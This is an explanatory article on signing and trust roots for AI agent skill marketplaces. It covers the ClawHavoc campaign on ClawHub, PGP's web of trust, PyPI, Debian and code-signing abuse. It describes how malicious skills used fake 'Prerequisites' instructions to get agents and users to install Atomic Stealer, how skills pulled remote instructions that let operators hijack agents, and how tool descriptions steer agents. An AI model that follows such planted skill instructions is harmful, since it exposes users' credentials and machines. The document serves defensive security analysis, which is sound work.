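# Trust roots for marketplaces of AI agent skills, tool servers and model components

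## What has to be trusted when an agent installs a skill, a tool server or a model?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone. It reads files, runs commands, calls web services and uses the results to choose its next step. Much of what an agent can do comes from components that strangers wrote, mostly skills, tool servers and model files. Users, and sometimes the agents themselves, fetch these components from a registry, a service that lists or stores software for others to download. A marketplace is a registry open to third-party publishers.

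Programmers have faced the same problem with ordinary software packages for decades. One of their main tools is the digital signature, which lets anyone check that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. How useful a signature is to the person installing the file depends on who holds the key, who vouches for the holder, and what the person wants to know.

### Skills, tool servers and models

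A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines an open format, requires the folder to contain a file named SKILL.md that opens with a name and description, followed by free-form instructions. The author may add scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. It loads the whole of SKILL.md when a user's request matches the description, and opens the other files only as the task requires. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, links each stage to a different abuse: false identity or excessive permissions in the opening block, manipulative instructions in the body, and hostile code in the scripts.

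A skill can access anything the agent can. OpenClaw, the agent involved in the events described below, runs on the user's own machine and executes shell commands, file operations and network requests. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report from Google's malware-scanning service, says the damage could extend to essentially the whole system unless the user runs the agent in a restricted environment. Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can also act through the accounts the agent has already logged in to.

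A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, such as searching a calendar or querying a database. It usually does so over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. The agent asks the server for a list of functions with written descriptions, and the language model chooses from that list, so the descriptions can steer the agent much as a skill's instructions do. A local tool server runs on the user's machine, normally with the user's own permissions, so a hostile one can read the same files the user can. A remote tool server runs on somebody else's machine, and the user has only its web address, with no program file to inspect. The server's operator has no direct access to the user's disk, but receives everything the agent sends, can return misleading text, and can change the program at any time.

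A model component is one or more files holding a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced and that determine how the model responds. Files in some formats, notably those built on Python's pickle, can run code as soon as a program opens them. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and labels. However, whoever trained the model may still have taught it to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, and nobody can reliably find such behaviour by examining the weights.

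### One skill from author to agent

Suppose a developer named Mira writes a skill called city-weather. It consists of a SKILL.md file and a short script, forecast.py, that requests tomorrow's forecast from a public weather service. She keeps both in a source repository and uploads version 1.0 to a marketplace. Tom searches the marketplace for "weather", picks city-weather and installs it, which copies the folder to his disk. The next morning he asks his agent whether he needs an umbrella. The agent matches the question to the skill's description, reads the instructions and runs the script.

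Someone could interfere at every step:

- **Before the upload**, an intruder on Mira's laptop, or a contributor with write access to her repository, could add a line to forecast.py.
- **At the marketplace**, an attacker with her stolen password could publish a version 1.1 under her name. The marketplace's staff, or anyone who has broken into its servers, could swap the stored file.
- **At installation**, Tom could pick city-weather1, which a stranger uploaded under a nearly identical name, or download from a mirror whose operator has altered the copy.
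- **On Tom's disk**, any other program running under his account can rewrite the folder, and an automatic update replaces it with whatever Mira's account publishes next.

A skill's behaviour can also change during use while its folder stays the same. If Mira's instructions send the agent to a web address for more instructions, whoever controls that address can change what the agent does at any time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company Snyk, found such external dependencies in 2.9 per cent of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and in 21 per cent of the skills its researchers had confirmed as malicious. One example was a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill checked moltbook.com every few hours and downloaded its own files again when a new version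 appeared, which in the researchers' view would let the site's operator hijack 1.5 million users.

And Mira herself could be the attacker.

### How signing works

To sign her skill, Mira packs the folder into one archive file and runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length called the digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter in forecast.py produces a completely different digest, and the designers of such functions aim to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same digest.

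Tom can use a digest to check whether a file is identical to the original, provided he gets the right digest from somewhere the attacker does not control. If it comes from the same server as the file, an intruder who swaps the file can swap the digest too. OpenClaw's marketplace documentation, *ClawHub*, describes two checks with this limit. For some plugins, OpenClaw compares the downloaded bytes with a digest that ClawHub supplies. For skills, the update command compares the content hash of local files with those of the registry's versions. These checks can catch a damaged download or a local edit, but not a swap by someone who controls the registry.

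Signing removes the dependence on the server. Mira generates a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values: a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she can give to anyone. She then computes

digest = Hash(archive)
signature = Sign(private key, digest)

and publishes the signature next to the archive. Tom's software computes the digest again from the archive it received and runs Verify(public key, digest, signature). The result is "true" only if the signature came from the matching private key and the archive is the one Mira signed.

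Tom still has to know that the public key is Mira's. Anyone can generate a key pair in a moment and label it "Mira". A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named identity, and a certificate authority is an organisation that issues such statements after checking the applicant in some way. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key, so Tom's software needs the authority's public key, and somebody has to vouch for that one as well. The regress ends at a trust root, the key or authority that a verifier accepts without further proof. In practice Tom rarely picks it. Whoever built his agent or operating system put a list of roots inside the software. (PGP, an older encryption program, did without central authorities and had users certify one another's keys, a scheme known as the web of trust.)

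With the archive, the signature and the certificate in hand, Tom's installer works through these steps in order and refuses the skill if any of them fails:

1. It takes the authority's public key from its own list of trust roots.
2. With that key, it checks the authority's signature on Mira's certificate.
3. It checks that the certificate was in date when Mira signed, that the authority has not revoked it, and that it allows its holder to sign software.
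4. It compares the name in the certificate with the publisher Tom meant to install from.
5. It computes the digest of the archive it received.
6. It checks Mira's signature against that digest, using the public key in the certificate.

Step 4 is easy to leave out, but the other steps protect much less without it. The stranger behind city-weather1 may hold a valid certificate in his own name, and his skill would pass every other step.

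The full procedure catches a swap on the marketplace's servers and an altered copy on a mirror. It catches an edit on Tom's disk only if his software keeps the signed archive and compares the folder with it before each use. It also stops a thief who has Mira's marketplace password but not her private key from publishing in her name. It does not catch the line that an intruder added before Mira signed, and it does not check text that the agent later fetches from the web.

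### Unchanged, by whom, and safe to use

Tom needs to know three things about city-weather: whether it has changed since Mira signed it, who published it, and whether it is safe to use. He can establish the first firmly by checking the digest and signature. The certificate shows who published the skill, but it is only as reliable as the authority's checks on the applicant. No step in the procedure tests whether the skill is safe, which depends on what its instructions and scripts do once the agent follows them. If Mira signed a skill that steals passwords, her signature would still verify.

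Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes a real counterpart of city-weather on ClawHub, a skill named rankaj that posed as a weather tool. Its code read OpenClaw's configuration file and sent the contents to an outside web address. According to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), that file holds the settings for paid AI services such as Claude and OpenAI. Neither report describes any tampering with rankaj. If its uploader had signed it, the signature would have verified.

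Koi found that the macOS malware behind most of the other malicious skills had an "ad hoc" signature, with the random identifier jhzhhfomng and no developer certificate from Apple. Such a signature makes it possible to detect changes to the program but does not identify who signed it.

### The ClawHub campaign of early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026 under the name Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot. Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January and the start of mass uploading to 31 January, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

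Nearly all the skills used the same trick. The attackers wrote long, professional-looking documentation (500 to 700 lines, by Antiy's account) and claimed under the heading "Prerequisites" that the skill needed a helper program. For Windows they supplied a password-protected ZIP archive, which kept virus scanners from looking inside. For macOS they asked the reader to paste a command from a text-sharing site into the terminal. The command fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals sell by monthly subscription and that collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The skills held almost no code. When VirusTotal examined one, a supposed Yahoo Finance tool, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the harmful step was in the setup instructions. Unit 42 adds that the text-sharing sites let attackers change what victims downloaded without editing the published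 skill.

A few uploaders hid the attack in working code instead. Koi found two skills for the prediction market Polymarket that had a backdoor around line 180 of an otherwise functional search program. The backdoor opened when the user ran an ordinary market search.

The published counts of malicious skills differ widely:

| Finder | Date (2026) | What it covered | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
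| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341, of which 335 from one campaign |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills from a single account, hightower6eu | 314 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 3,984 skills; only cases confirmed by hand | 76 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's whole history | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | ClawHub after it had passed 10,700 skills | 824 |

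Timing explains part of the spread. Antiy attributes 354 skills to hightower6eu on 31 January alone and 677 by 5 February, so a snapshot taken on 1 February would have missed many of them.

Koi's first figure also covers only the skills ClawHub listed at the time, while Antiy's covers every skill that had ever appeared there, including those the operators had since removed. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reports that ClawHub's public backup on GitHub kept serving skills after they were deleted from the marketplace. Antiy does not say whether it counted from that backup, but doing so would explain much of the difference between the two figures.

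The totals also depend on what counts as one skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count each pair of author and skill name once, however many versions exist, but count a copy under a new name or author separately. Antiy counts "packages" and gives no rule for versions, so some of its 1,184 may be successive versions of one skill. Dozens of Koi's 341 entries differ only in a random suffix.

Finally, the researchers required different levels of proof. Snyk's count of 76 is low because its researchers had no time to review by hand everything their scanners flagged, and they say the true total was higher. Two other counts are close to Koi's. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto* found 386 malicious skills, and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* classed around 17 per cent of the skills its researchers analysed in the first week of February as malicious, compared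 with 12 per cent for Koi.

The figure of 341 is probably best read as the number of malicious skills a user could have come across on about 1 February, and 1,184 as an upper figure for uploads up to 5 February. Neither is a number of victims. Antiy found 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious packages from one account, but Snyk's researchers warn that publishers can inflate download figures.

The reports agree much more closely on how few publishers were involved. Antiy traced its 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, two of which uploaded 90 per cent of them. Guo and colleagues recovered deleted skills from the files' edit history and had two researchers check each one. They collected 703 from 50 accounts, and 81 per cent of the skills came from two of those accounts.

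Those publishers had to prove very little. Antiy reports that ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least one week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that no marketplace tied a publication to a verified identity, so nobody could have distinguished the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. In May 2026 OpenClaw still stated the one-week rule, although ClawHub had by then added automated scanning of uploads. The July version of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* requires only that the account be old enough to pass, and gives no minimum age.

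The rule confirmed that whoever uploaded a skill controlled a particular GitHub account, and it meant that a banned uploader had to wait a week before using a new account. Requiring signatures would have added little on its own, because the person behind hightower6eu could have generated a key in seconds and signed all 677 packages with it.

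## Why did PGP's web of trust fail for software packages, and where did it work?

Phil Zimmermann published PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Under its web of trust, each user's copy of the program determines which keys to accept based on other users' certifications. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, accepted PGP signatures for years but dropped them in 2023 because most of the signing keys were useless for checking signatures. Debian, a Linux distribution maintained by volunteers, still requires a PGP signature on every upload.

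### How the software decides that a key is valid

A PGP key carries a label, usually its owner's name and email address. Anyone convinced that the key belongs to that person can certify it by signing the key and its label with their own private key. This produces a certificate like the one in Mira's case, except that any user can issue one. People publish keys and certifications on keyservers, public databases that anyone can search and add to.

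The program keeps two ratings for each key. Validity is how sure the user can be that the key belongs to the person named on it. Trust is how far the user relies on that person to certify other people's keys properly. The program computes validity, while the user sets trust by hand and it stays on the user's machine. According to O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority*, a book chapter on PGP, most people confuse the two, and even experts sometimes do.

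GnuPG, the free implementation that most Linux systems use, accepts a key as valid by default if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The user certified the key personally, or at least one fully trusted person did, or at least three marginally trusted people did. Each certifier's own key must already be valid.
2. The chain of certifications from the user's own key to this one is no more than five steps long.

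Suppose Tom wants to know whether a key labelled "Mira" is really hers before he installs city-weather. He has met Ana, Ben and Carla and certified their keys himself. Ana has certified Dev's key, and Ben, Carla and Dev have each certified Mira's. Tom trusts Ana fully as a certifier, and Ben, Carla and Dev marginally.

| Key | Who certified it | Tom's trust in the owner as a certifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
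| Ana | Tom | Full | Valid, because Tom certified it |
| Ben | Tom | Marginal | Valid, because Tom certified it |
| Carla | Tom | Marginal | Valid, because Tom certified it |
| Dev | Ana | Marginal | Valid, on one fully trusted certifier |
| Mira | Ben, Carla, Dev | Not set | Valid, on three marginally trusted certifiers |

GnuPG starts from Tom's key and accepts Ana's, Ben's and Carla's keys first, then Dev's because Ana signed it, and finally Mira's. The longest chain, from Tom through Ana and Dev to Mira, has three steps, well within the limit.

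The outcome depends on Tom's private opinions. If he lowers Ana's rating to marginal, Dev's key has only one marginal certification and is no longer fully valid. Dev's certification of Mira's key then stops counting, which leaves her with two certifiers instead of three. GnuPG will no longer treat her key as valid, although nothing about Mira or her key has changed.

Tom's full trust in Ana makes Dev's key valid, but Tom still has to decide for himself whether to rely on Dev's certifications. According to GnuPG's wiki, a certification has no effect until the user marks the certifier as a trusted introducer. This rule protects users from fake keys. The person behind hightower6eu could have generated a thousand keys that all certified one another, and Tom's software would have ignored them all, since no chain of certifications led to them from his own key. However, the rule also excludes honest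 strangers. Tom can only verify publishers who are a few certifications away, and only after he has rated the people in between.

### What a certification leaves out

During a dispute among Linux kernel developers about key signing, a developer writing as tglx (2011) argued that a web of signed keys only establishes who somebody is. If Linus Torvalds signs Adrian's key, he wrote, others can be fairly sure that the person using it is Adrian, but the signature does not earn Adrian an account on the project's servers. Gunnar Wolf (2016), who helps look after Debian's keys, makes the same point about Debian in *Learning from our keyring*. Key signatures "do not imply friendship or trust", he wrote, and show only that an identifiable person controls a key pair.

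For software packages, the web of trust's most damaging omission is that it doesn't record who may release which package. Suppose Dev, or somebody who has stolen his key, signs a fake version of city-weather. Tom's software will report a good signature from a valid key, because it has no record that only Mira may release that skill. GnuPG only distinguishes trusted keys from untrusted ones. Donald Stufft, a PyPI administrator, raised this problem in 2016. *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* (Finney, 2017) quotes his argument that his own valid signature on the popular package `requests` should count for no more than an invalid one, since he had no right to release it.

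William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, writes in *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem* (2023) that a user verifying a package must know the signer's public key in advance and which packages that signer may sign. The web of trust addresses only the first requirement. The second requires a list matching packages to keys, and PyPI had no such list for PGP.

A certification also doesn't show whether the key's owner is careful with the private key or the code, and it becomes less reliable over time. Debian developers have usually made certifications with no expiry date. Wolf asked his colleagues whether they still recognised everyone they had signed for in the past decade, let alone could say that those people still controlled their keys.

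### Why most people could not use it

The web of trust needs users who can judge both keys and people. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary users could manage even PGP's simpler tasks. They chose version 5.0 because its graphical interface was good by general standards. The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played a political campaign coordinator and had 90 minutes to send five colleagues a secret itinerary in a signed and encrypted email.

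Four of the twelve participants managed it. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe the software had encrypted it for him. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. Another generated a new key pair for each colleague.

Whitten and Tygar built a tiny web of trust into the test by certifying all the team's keys with the campaign manager's key and placing them on a public keyserver. Eight participants fetched the keys, and three of those expressed some concern about whether to trust the keys. One noticed the manager's certifications and took them as evidence that the keys were genuine. None of the three looked at PGP's validity and trust ratings, which were meant for this decision. Whitten and Tygar thought the ratings could even do harm, since PGP derived validity from the trust settings automatically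 and users might change those settings without realising it.

The study had only twelve participants, and checking a signature on a package takes fewer steps than encrypting an email, but the hard part of both is deciding which key is the right one. The study probably understates that difficulty, since Whitten and Tygar left certifying keys and judging certifications out of their minimum standard for usable software. Later tools did not obviously help. In a 2015 study of Mailvelope, which adds PGP to webmail, pairs of people tried to exchange encrypted messages. Nine pairs failed, and according to BuzzFeed News only one of the nine got as far as exchanging public keys.

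### The flood of June 2019

Expert users had a different problem. SKS, the main keyserver network, let anybody attach a certification to anybody else's key. The servers copied new entries to one another and never deleted any. This suited the web of trust, where strangers were supposed to vouch for each other freely, but it also meant that one person could flood a key with junk certifications.

In June 2019 somebody flooded the keys of two prominent PGP developers, Daniel Kahn Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen, with bogus certifications. Gillmor (2019), in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, counted about 55,000 on his own key, which had grown to 17 megabytes, and reported that Hansen's was more than twice as bad. GnuPG could usually no longer import Gillmor's key from a keyserver. On machines that already held the flooded key, checking one of his signatures on a software release took 145 seconds of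 processor time instead of less than one. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations*, a guide written for the Tor anonymity project, later listed ten flooded keys, including Zimmermann's and the one that signs the Tor Browser.

The bogus certifications damaged availability but did not make any false key valid, because GnuPG gives no weight to certifiers whom the user has not marked as trusted. Users needed to refresh their keys from time to time to learn which ones their owners had revoked, but refreshing also downloaded the bogus certifications. Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, worried most about people such as medical workers and reporters in war zones, who would run the recommended refresh command, see GnuPG break and stop using it.

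On 9 July 2019, Werner Koch released GnuPG 2.2.17, which by default ignores all third-party certifications that arrive from a keyserver (Koch, 2019, *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*). In his note on the code change, reproduced in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk*, he acknowledged that this makes keyservers unusable for obtaining web-of-trust keys. A newer keyserver, keys.openpgp.org, already distributed keys without third-party certifications.

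GnuPG still computes validity by the old rule, but it no longer has a public supply of certifications to apply it to. Users who want certifications have to exchange certified keys by email or find them on some other site. The change also broke a working system in Arch Linux, another distribution. A day later, Schwartz (2019) reported in *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman* that Arch's package manager could no longer establish which packagers to accept, and Arch restored the old behaviour. Researchers were still working on a repair years later, including Wolf (2025) in a doctoral thesis, *A certificate-poisoning-resistant protocol for the synchronization of Web of Trust networks*.

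### PyPI's audit

PyPI had let publishers upload a PGP signature with each file, but did little else with the signatures. Its administrators had already removed them from the website's pages, and pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, neither downloaded nor checked them.

In May 2023 PyPI's administrators looked at what three years of this had produced. Stufft, in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, gives the results:

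- Publishers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures, made with 1,069 different keys.
- About 30 per cent of the keys were not on any major public keyserver.
- Nearly half of the remaining keys failed for other reasons, such as an expired signature or no proper link between the key and a name.
- That left 36 per cent of the keys, or roughly 385, that anybody could "meaningfully" verify.

Stufft calls a signature meaningfully verifiable if it is correct and its key has not expired and carries identifying information that could help someone tell whether it is the right key. This test does not require a chain of certifications between the user and the publisher, so 36 per cent is an upper limit on the share of keys that the web of trust could have helped with. Stufft adds that even if those 385 or so keys had made all 50,000 signatures, they would have covered only 0.3 per cent of the files that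 publishers uploaded in the period.

The 2019 flood, rather than publishers' carelessness, may have caused some of the failures. keys.openpgp.org withholds the name and address on a key until the owner confirms them, and a key without a name cannot pass Stufft's test. The audit also measured what a stranger could do with a public keyserver, which is a fair test for most PyPI users but not for someone who got the publisher's key another way.

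PyPI then began silently discarding any PGP signatures that publishers upload. Stufft's reason was the maintenance work, not the storage space. Every new feature that touched file storage had to allow for signatures, and he could see no benefit in return.

### Debian's closed circle

In December 2025, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". One reply named Debian's developers, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel. Both projects use PGP within a group whose members they know.

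According to the Debian Wiki, anyone who wants to join Debian must present a key signed by at least two existing members. Members traditionally sign keys in person after checking identity documents, often at a "key-signing party" at the project's yearly conference. A small team then adds the key to the project's keyring, the list of keys the project accepts. *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* (Wolf and Quiroga, 2018) reports that Debian's active keyrings held around 1,500 keys in December 2016, while the SKS keyserver network held more than 4 million.

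The team updates the list by hand. Debian says developers can submit key updates at any time, but a person reviews them before they take effect, generally about once a month. The update in the changelog for McDowell (2024), for example, adds one new developer's key, replaces another's and removes a third, each by name. The keyring package was still receiving new versions in June 2026.

A package passes through several checks on its way to a user:

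1. The developer signs the upload with their PGP key.
2. Debian's archive software checks the signature against the keyring and refuses uploads from anybody else.
3. The archive publishes a file named Release, which fixes the digests of everything it offers, and signs it with the archive's own key.
4. The user's package manager, apt, checks the signature on Release with a key that came with the operating system, and then checks the digest of each package it downloads.

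apt does step 4 without any prompting. It has checked signatures since version 0.6, according to Debian's *apt-secure*, and current versions by default refuse to fetch data from a repository with no signed Release file. Because the APT manual's default installation includes the necessary keys, a user who keeps to Debian's own packages never has to manage one.

Debian's users rely on a single key that belongs to the project, and the project uses the web of trust only internally, to decide whom to admit. Wolf and Quiroga say that a fully decentralised web of trust was insufficient by itself, and call Debian's version "curated". Debian also does not use cryptography to limit permissions, so any full developer can upload any package without supervision, and the software ends up on millions of computers. The project accepts this because it has limited who can become a developer. A member who turned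 malicious could still sign a harmful package, and it would pass every check.

Debian's web of trust has had failures. At the project's 2006 conference, a well-known developer presented an official-looking identity document from the "Transnational Republic", which is not a state. Wolf and Quiroga blame the format, in which more than 150 people filed past one another and each assumed that somebody else had checked properly. From the following year, members met in a more relaxed way and signed fewer keys, with more care. Maintenance has also been disruptive. In January 2015 the keyring team removed all keys shorter than 2,048 bits because attackers might soon have been able to break them. This cut off 252 developers, about a quarter of the project, although Wolf and Quiroga think most of them had already drifted away. Debian announced at the time that anyone who wanted to return needed an active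 member to submit the request.

Arch Linux applies GnuPG's three-certifier rule. The project has a small set of master keys, and packages are acceptable only if at least three master-key holders have signed the packager's key, according to ArchWiki. Arch had five master keys when it introduced the system in 2011, and *Do you want Heads Ups about the Signing System* (2011), a thread on its developers' mailing list, explains that users should set each to marginal trust. One rogue or careless master-key holder therefore cannot admit a packager alone. The calculation is the same as in Tom's example, except that Arch chooses the certifiers.

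A registry such as PyPI cannot easily copy this because it has hundreds of thousands of maintainers, most of whom will never meet, and it exists to accept packages from strangers. The same is true of ClawHub.

### Would a few careful verifiers have been enough?

In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* (2023), a discussion on the Python forum, one developer argued that PyPI was wrong to judge signatures by the number of signed packages. Some people had taken the trouble to confirm certain publishers' keys, the developer said, and could then check those publishers' packages. Another participant pointed out that publishers had little reason to sign, because PyPI's administrators had been talking about dropping support for signatures for years. The share of uploads with a signature had fallen from 4 per cent in 2016 to 0.3 per cent.

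The argument is reasonable. A packager who recorded a publisher's key years ago can detect a file that an intruder has swapped on PyPI's servers, which pip could not do. If that packager works for Debian, everyone who installs the Debian package benefits. How much this helped in practice depends on whether such packagers existed and what they did when a check failed.

Stufft knew of only one tool that checked PyPI's signatures, Debian's uscan, which fetches new releases from their original publishers. Packagers had to enter each publisher's key into uscan by hand. In his experience, when a check failed they often switched it off for that project or replaced the old key with the new one without investigating. Barry Warsaw, who published Python packages and maintained packages in Debian, defended the feature. But in *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (2016), he admitted that he did not know how many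 packagers used it and found it hard to trace an authoritative key for other people's projects. He had it switched on for his own packages, which he signed with his own key. He wrote in a later message that if a publisher's key changed, uscan would report a problem and he would have to work out the new key.

Two people's experience of one tool is weak evidence, but it suggests that few users verified signatures carefully, and that those who did tended to become less careful when a key changed, which is when an attack would show. Few people complained publicly about the broken signatures on PyPI, and more probably would have if many had been checking.

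Careful verifiers did not lose much when PyPI dropped PGP support in 2023. OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, had long published its signatures on a separate site, where Linux distributions knew to look for them. Anybody willing to confirm a publisher's key independently can also fetch the signature from somewhere other than PyPI. Paul Barker's complaint seems fairer. In *Thoughts on PyPI, PGP and Sigstore*, he accepts that PGP support was poor but would have kept it until PyPI had a replacement ready. He favoured Sigstore, a system that ties signatures to account logins. LWN reports that a Python developer later proposed using Sigstore in place of PGP for Python's own releases.

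The defenders mostly had pinning in mind, in which the verifier records one publisher's key and accepts nothing else. Pinning works without keyservers or certifications, but it depends on getting the right key the first time. One contributor to *GnuPG signatures on PyPI* warned that if PyPI made signatures compulsory, packagers would be tempted to skip that step and take the key from the publisher's PyPI account. They would then still be trusting PyPI, but with more complicated software. Tom, who found city-weather through a search and has never dealt with Mira, would likewise be trusting the marketplace if it supplied her key along with her skill.

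## What did package registries learn from asking publishers to sign?

PGP left users to work out who owned each key. Microsoft instead relies on commercial authorities that check publishers and sell them certificates. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires a signature on every upload. npm, its JavaScript counterpart, signs packages itself. Docker, whose registry distributes programs as ready-to-run container images, made signing optional. Almost all publishers signed where the registry required it, and very few did elsewhere. Even on Maven Central, nearly a third of the signatures failed when researchers checked them.

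### Certificates for Windows programs

Microsoft's signing scheme, Authenticode, dates from the mid-1990s. An early use was for ActiveX controls, small programs that Internet Explorer could install from a web page after a prompt showing the publisher's name. Windows still shows that name when a program asks for administrator rights, and SmartScreen, Microsoft's filter for downloaded files, considers the publisher's reputation. Some antivirus products also examine signed files less closely. A certificate is therefore valuable to malware authors if it doesn't reveal who they are.

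Some attackers lie to the certificate authority. In January 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) studied how malware authors obtained valid signatures, starting with 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on users' computers. Removing unsigned files, adware and files with incomplete certificate chains left 153,853. The study counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it, which left 325 files, few enough to examine by hand.

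Of those, 136 had signatures that did not verify, mostly because somebody had apparently copied them from another program. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. To find out how attackers got the certificates, the researchers checked what else each one had signed. If a certificate had also signed harmless programs, it probably belonged to an honest publisher whose key had leaked. If it had signed only malware, an attacker had probably obtained it from an authority, and company registers helped to show whether the name on it belonged to a real firm.

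| How the attacker got a valid signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole an honest publisher's key | 72 |
| Infected a developer's machine, so that the publisher signed the malicious code unawares | 3 |
| Got a certificate in the name of a real company or person | 22 |
| Got a certificate through a shell company | 5 |
| Unclear | 9 |

The researchers emailed 23 of the publishers whose keys seemed to have leaked. Eight replied, and all eight confirmed that the certificates were theirs. Five had not known about the abuse.

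Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when software looks for a signature without checking it properly. They made ten samples by copying signatures from other files onto five ransomware programs. None of the signatures could pass verification, yet 34 antivirus products missed at least one of the samples after detecting the same program unsigned.

Authorities can revoke an abused certificate, but this works less well for software than for websites. A publisher can have a timestamping service certify when it signed a program, and the signature then stays valid after the certificate expires. Honest publishers need this for old software, but it helps malware too. To invalidate the malware, the authority has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count. If the date is too early, honest programs stop verifying, and if it is too late, the malware still verifies. The authorities had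 revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, and for seven they had chosen a date after the malware's timestamp. The researchers estimated that about 80 per cent of abused certificates remain unrevoked more than five and a half years after first being used to sign malware. A follow-up paper, *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), found that some computers went on trusting certificates even after revocation.

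The newest and largest count suggests that little has improved. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million malicious Windows files with signatures, dating from 2006 to 2024. About 1.3 million were malware and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware. Four-fifths of the malware had signatures that failed verification, but 228,206 malware files were signed with 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities, about a hundred times as many certificates as Kim and colleagues had found. The authorities had revoked 17.6 per cent of these certificates, against 24 per cent in the earlier study. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious when only three engines flagged it. At the time of the study, 91,346 of the malware files still passed Microsoft's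 verification tool.

It is less clear whether stealing a key is still the usual method. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, studied four leading underground sellers of Authenticode certificates. According to their slides, OWASP's *Black Market of Code signings certs*, the certificates appeared to come directly from the authorities, possibly through shell companies or impersonation. That fits poorly with the 72 stolen keys that Kim and colleagues counted. Kim and colleagues may have overcounted thefts, since a criminal who bought a certificate and signed one harmless program with it would have looked like a victim. Zhao and colleagues relied instead on the reasons authorities publish for revoking certificates, but could classify only 536 of the 11,797. Of those 536, 238 involved stolen keys and 298 involved real or invented identities that attackers used to deceive an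 authority.

Attackers need to deceive only one authority, because any authority can issue a certificate in any company's name. Kim and colleagues counted 210 authorities. Attackers also apply repeatedly under slightly altered names, so that they have a spare certificate if one is revoked. Zhao and colleagues found 315 cases of malware that escaped revocation in this way. Some applicants used look-alike letters, as in "AppIe" with a capital I for the l. If Tom's installer shows him a publisher's name and leaves him to judge it, he is unlikely to notice the substitution.

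### Compulsory signatures on Maven Central

Maven Central has required PGP signatures since 2005. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PyPI, Docker Hub (Docker's public registry) and Hugging Face, the main registry for AI models. The study covered packages with at least five versions between January 2015 and December 2023. It included every qualifying package from the other three registries, but only a random sample of 49,959 from Maven Central because Maven had so many files.

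Publishers signed 97.1 per cent of the Maven files released in 2023. Most of the unsigned files probably came from other Java registries, whose packages Maven exempts from its signing requirement. Over the whole period, however, only 68.5 per cent of the signatures were valid. In 2023 more than 99 per cent of the failures involved the public key, which had usually expired or was missing from the keyservers.

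The figure is low partly because the researchers counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid when the publisher signed. Of the Maven files with expired keys, 16.8 per cent were signed after the key expired, so their signatures were never valid. Counting the rest as valid would raise Maven's share of valid signatures to about 88 per cent. But a user who downloads an old package today still gets an expiry warning, and the package had a newer version with an unexpired key in only about a quarter of these cases.

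The test for a valid signature was also narrow. Schorlemmer and colleagues looked for each key on four public keyservers and had GnuPG check the signature against it. A signature could therefore pass even if the key's holder had no right to release the package.

### When the registry signs

npm spares publishers this work by signing packages after they upload them. Publishers have no keys to lose, and users need only npm's. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out the cost, which is that users cannot detect a change made while the package was in the registry's hands. If ClawHub worked this way, Tom could tell whether a mirror had altered city-weather. But a thief with Mira's marketplace password could upload a malicious version 1.1, and ClawHub would sign it like any other upload.

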